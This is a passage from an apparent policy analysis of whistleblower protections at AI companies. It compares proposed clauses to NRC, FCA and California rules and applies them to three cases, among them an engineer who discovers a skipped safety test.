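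No rule in the four sectors matches clause 4. The nearest are California's ban on forcing child-abuse reporters to identify themselves to their employer and the FCA's ban on asking departing workers about protected disclosures. Both would achieve little if the employer could order colleagues to provide the same information. Clause 4 covers only disclosures that the law protects, so staff must still report someone who copies model weights to a personal account. This limit addresses a concern that a security team might reasonably raise, that colleagues would not report a thief who posed as a whistleblower.

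Clause 5 turns the NRC's warning to employers into a promise by the company. The promise covers only the failure to tell the company about a breach. If an employee concealed a breach for a year and then emailed the Attorney General at the last minute, the company could still discipline that employee for causing the breach or falsifying records. Section 50.7 similarly lets employers punish people for legitimate reasons, and it does not protect someone who deliberately caused a violation without the employer's direction.

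Clause 5 has a more awkward problem, because employees can use it only by revealing that they went to an authority. The company could avoid this by punishing late reports only when the employee helped to cause or hide the breach. It would lose only the threat of punishment for other late reports, which probably does little to make people report.

The first half of clause 6 resembles the US rules on "Safeguards Information", such as details of a nuclear plant's security. Those rules limit who may see the information and how people may send it. The promise to keep records comes from Part 21, which requires companies to keep their evaluations for at least five years and let the NRC inspect them. Staff who are unsure whether material is hazardous can leave it where it is and tell the authority that it exists. This addresses an objection an employer might raise, that staff will misjudge what is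 hazardous. A company that tells the public it ran a test should want to be able to prove it, even if its lawyers dislike keeping records that a court could later demand.

### The three cases under the policy

In Case A, the engineer must report the skipped test to Compliance, the Attorney General, or both. If the engineer goes to the Attorney General first, the company can't treat the delay in telling Compliance as misconduct. The engineer can name the relevant log without copying it, and a manager who deletes the log breaks a written company rule. The policy does not require the company itself to tell the Attorney General about the skipped test. Executives could promise to do so, but only a law like Part 21 would penalize them for breaking that promise.

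In Case B, the engineer has to tell the company. Clause 2 does not normally allow an outside report about a red-teaming rule if no law or serious danger is involved. No authority is responsible for enforcing that rule either. This suits the company, which is fair as long as it protects the people who comply. If only the policy promises that protection, the engineer might struggle to enforce it. California could copy the FCA and require AI developers to prevent retaliation against staff who report breaches of company policy internally. This would be a modest reform, since it would not send any more reports to the government.

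In Case C, nobody has broken a rule, so the engineer has no duty to report. Clause 2 still allows the engineer to report a serious danger to an authority, even one too small to count as a catastrophic risk under SB 53. But a company policy can't give the Attorney General the power or expertise to act on the report. The engineer should probably raise the concern internally as well, unless they have a particular reason to fear doing so.

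The NRC has had a procedure that lets employees file a formal dissent when they believe a lawful decision is unsafe, and requires managers to respond. An AI company could offer the same, with a written answer before the model's release and a copy for the board. The NRC's experience suggests that the company should not expect too much from the procedure. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and Safety Culture* (2017) found that many NRC employees feared reprisal and were unwilling to contradict the agency's official conclusions. The NRC has since overhauled its programme for differing views, according to Nuclear News' *NRC proposes security regulation changes* (2026).
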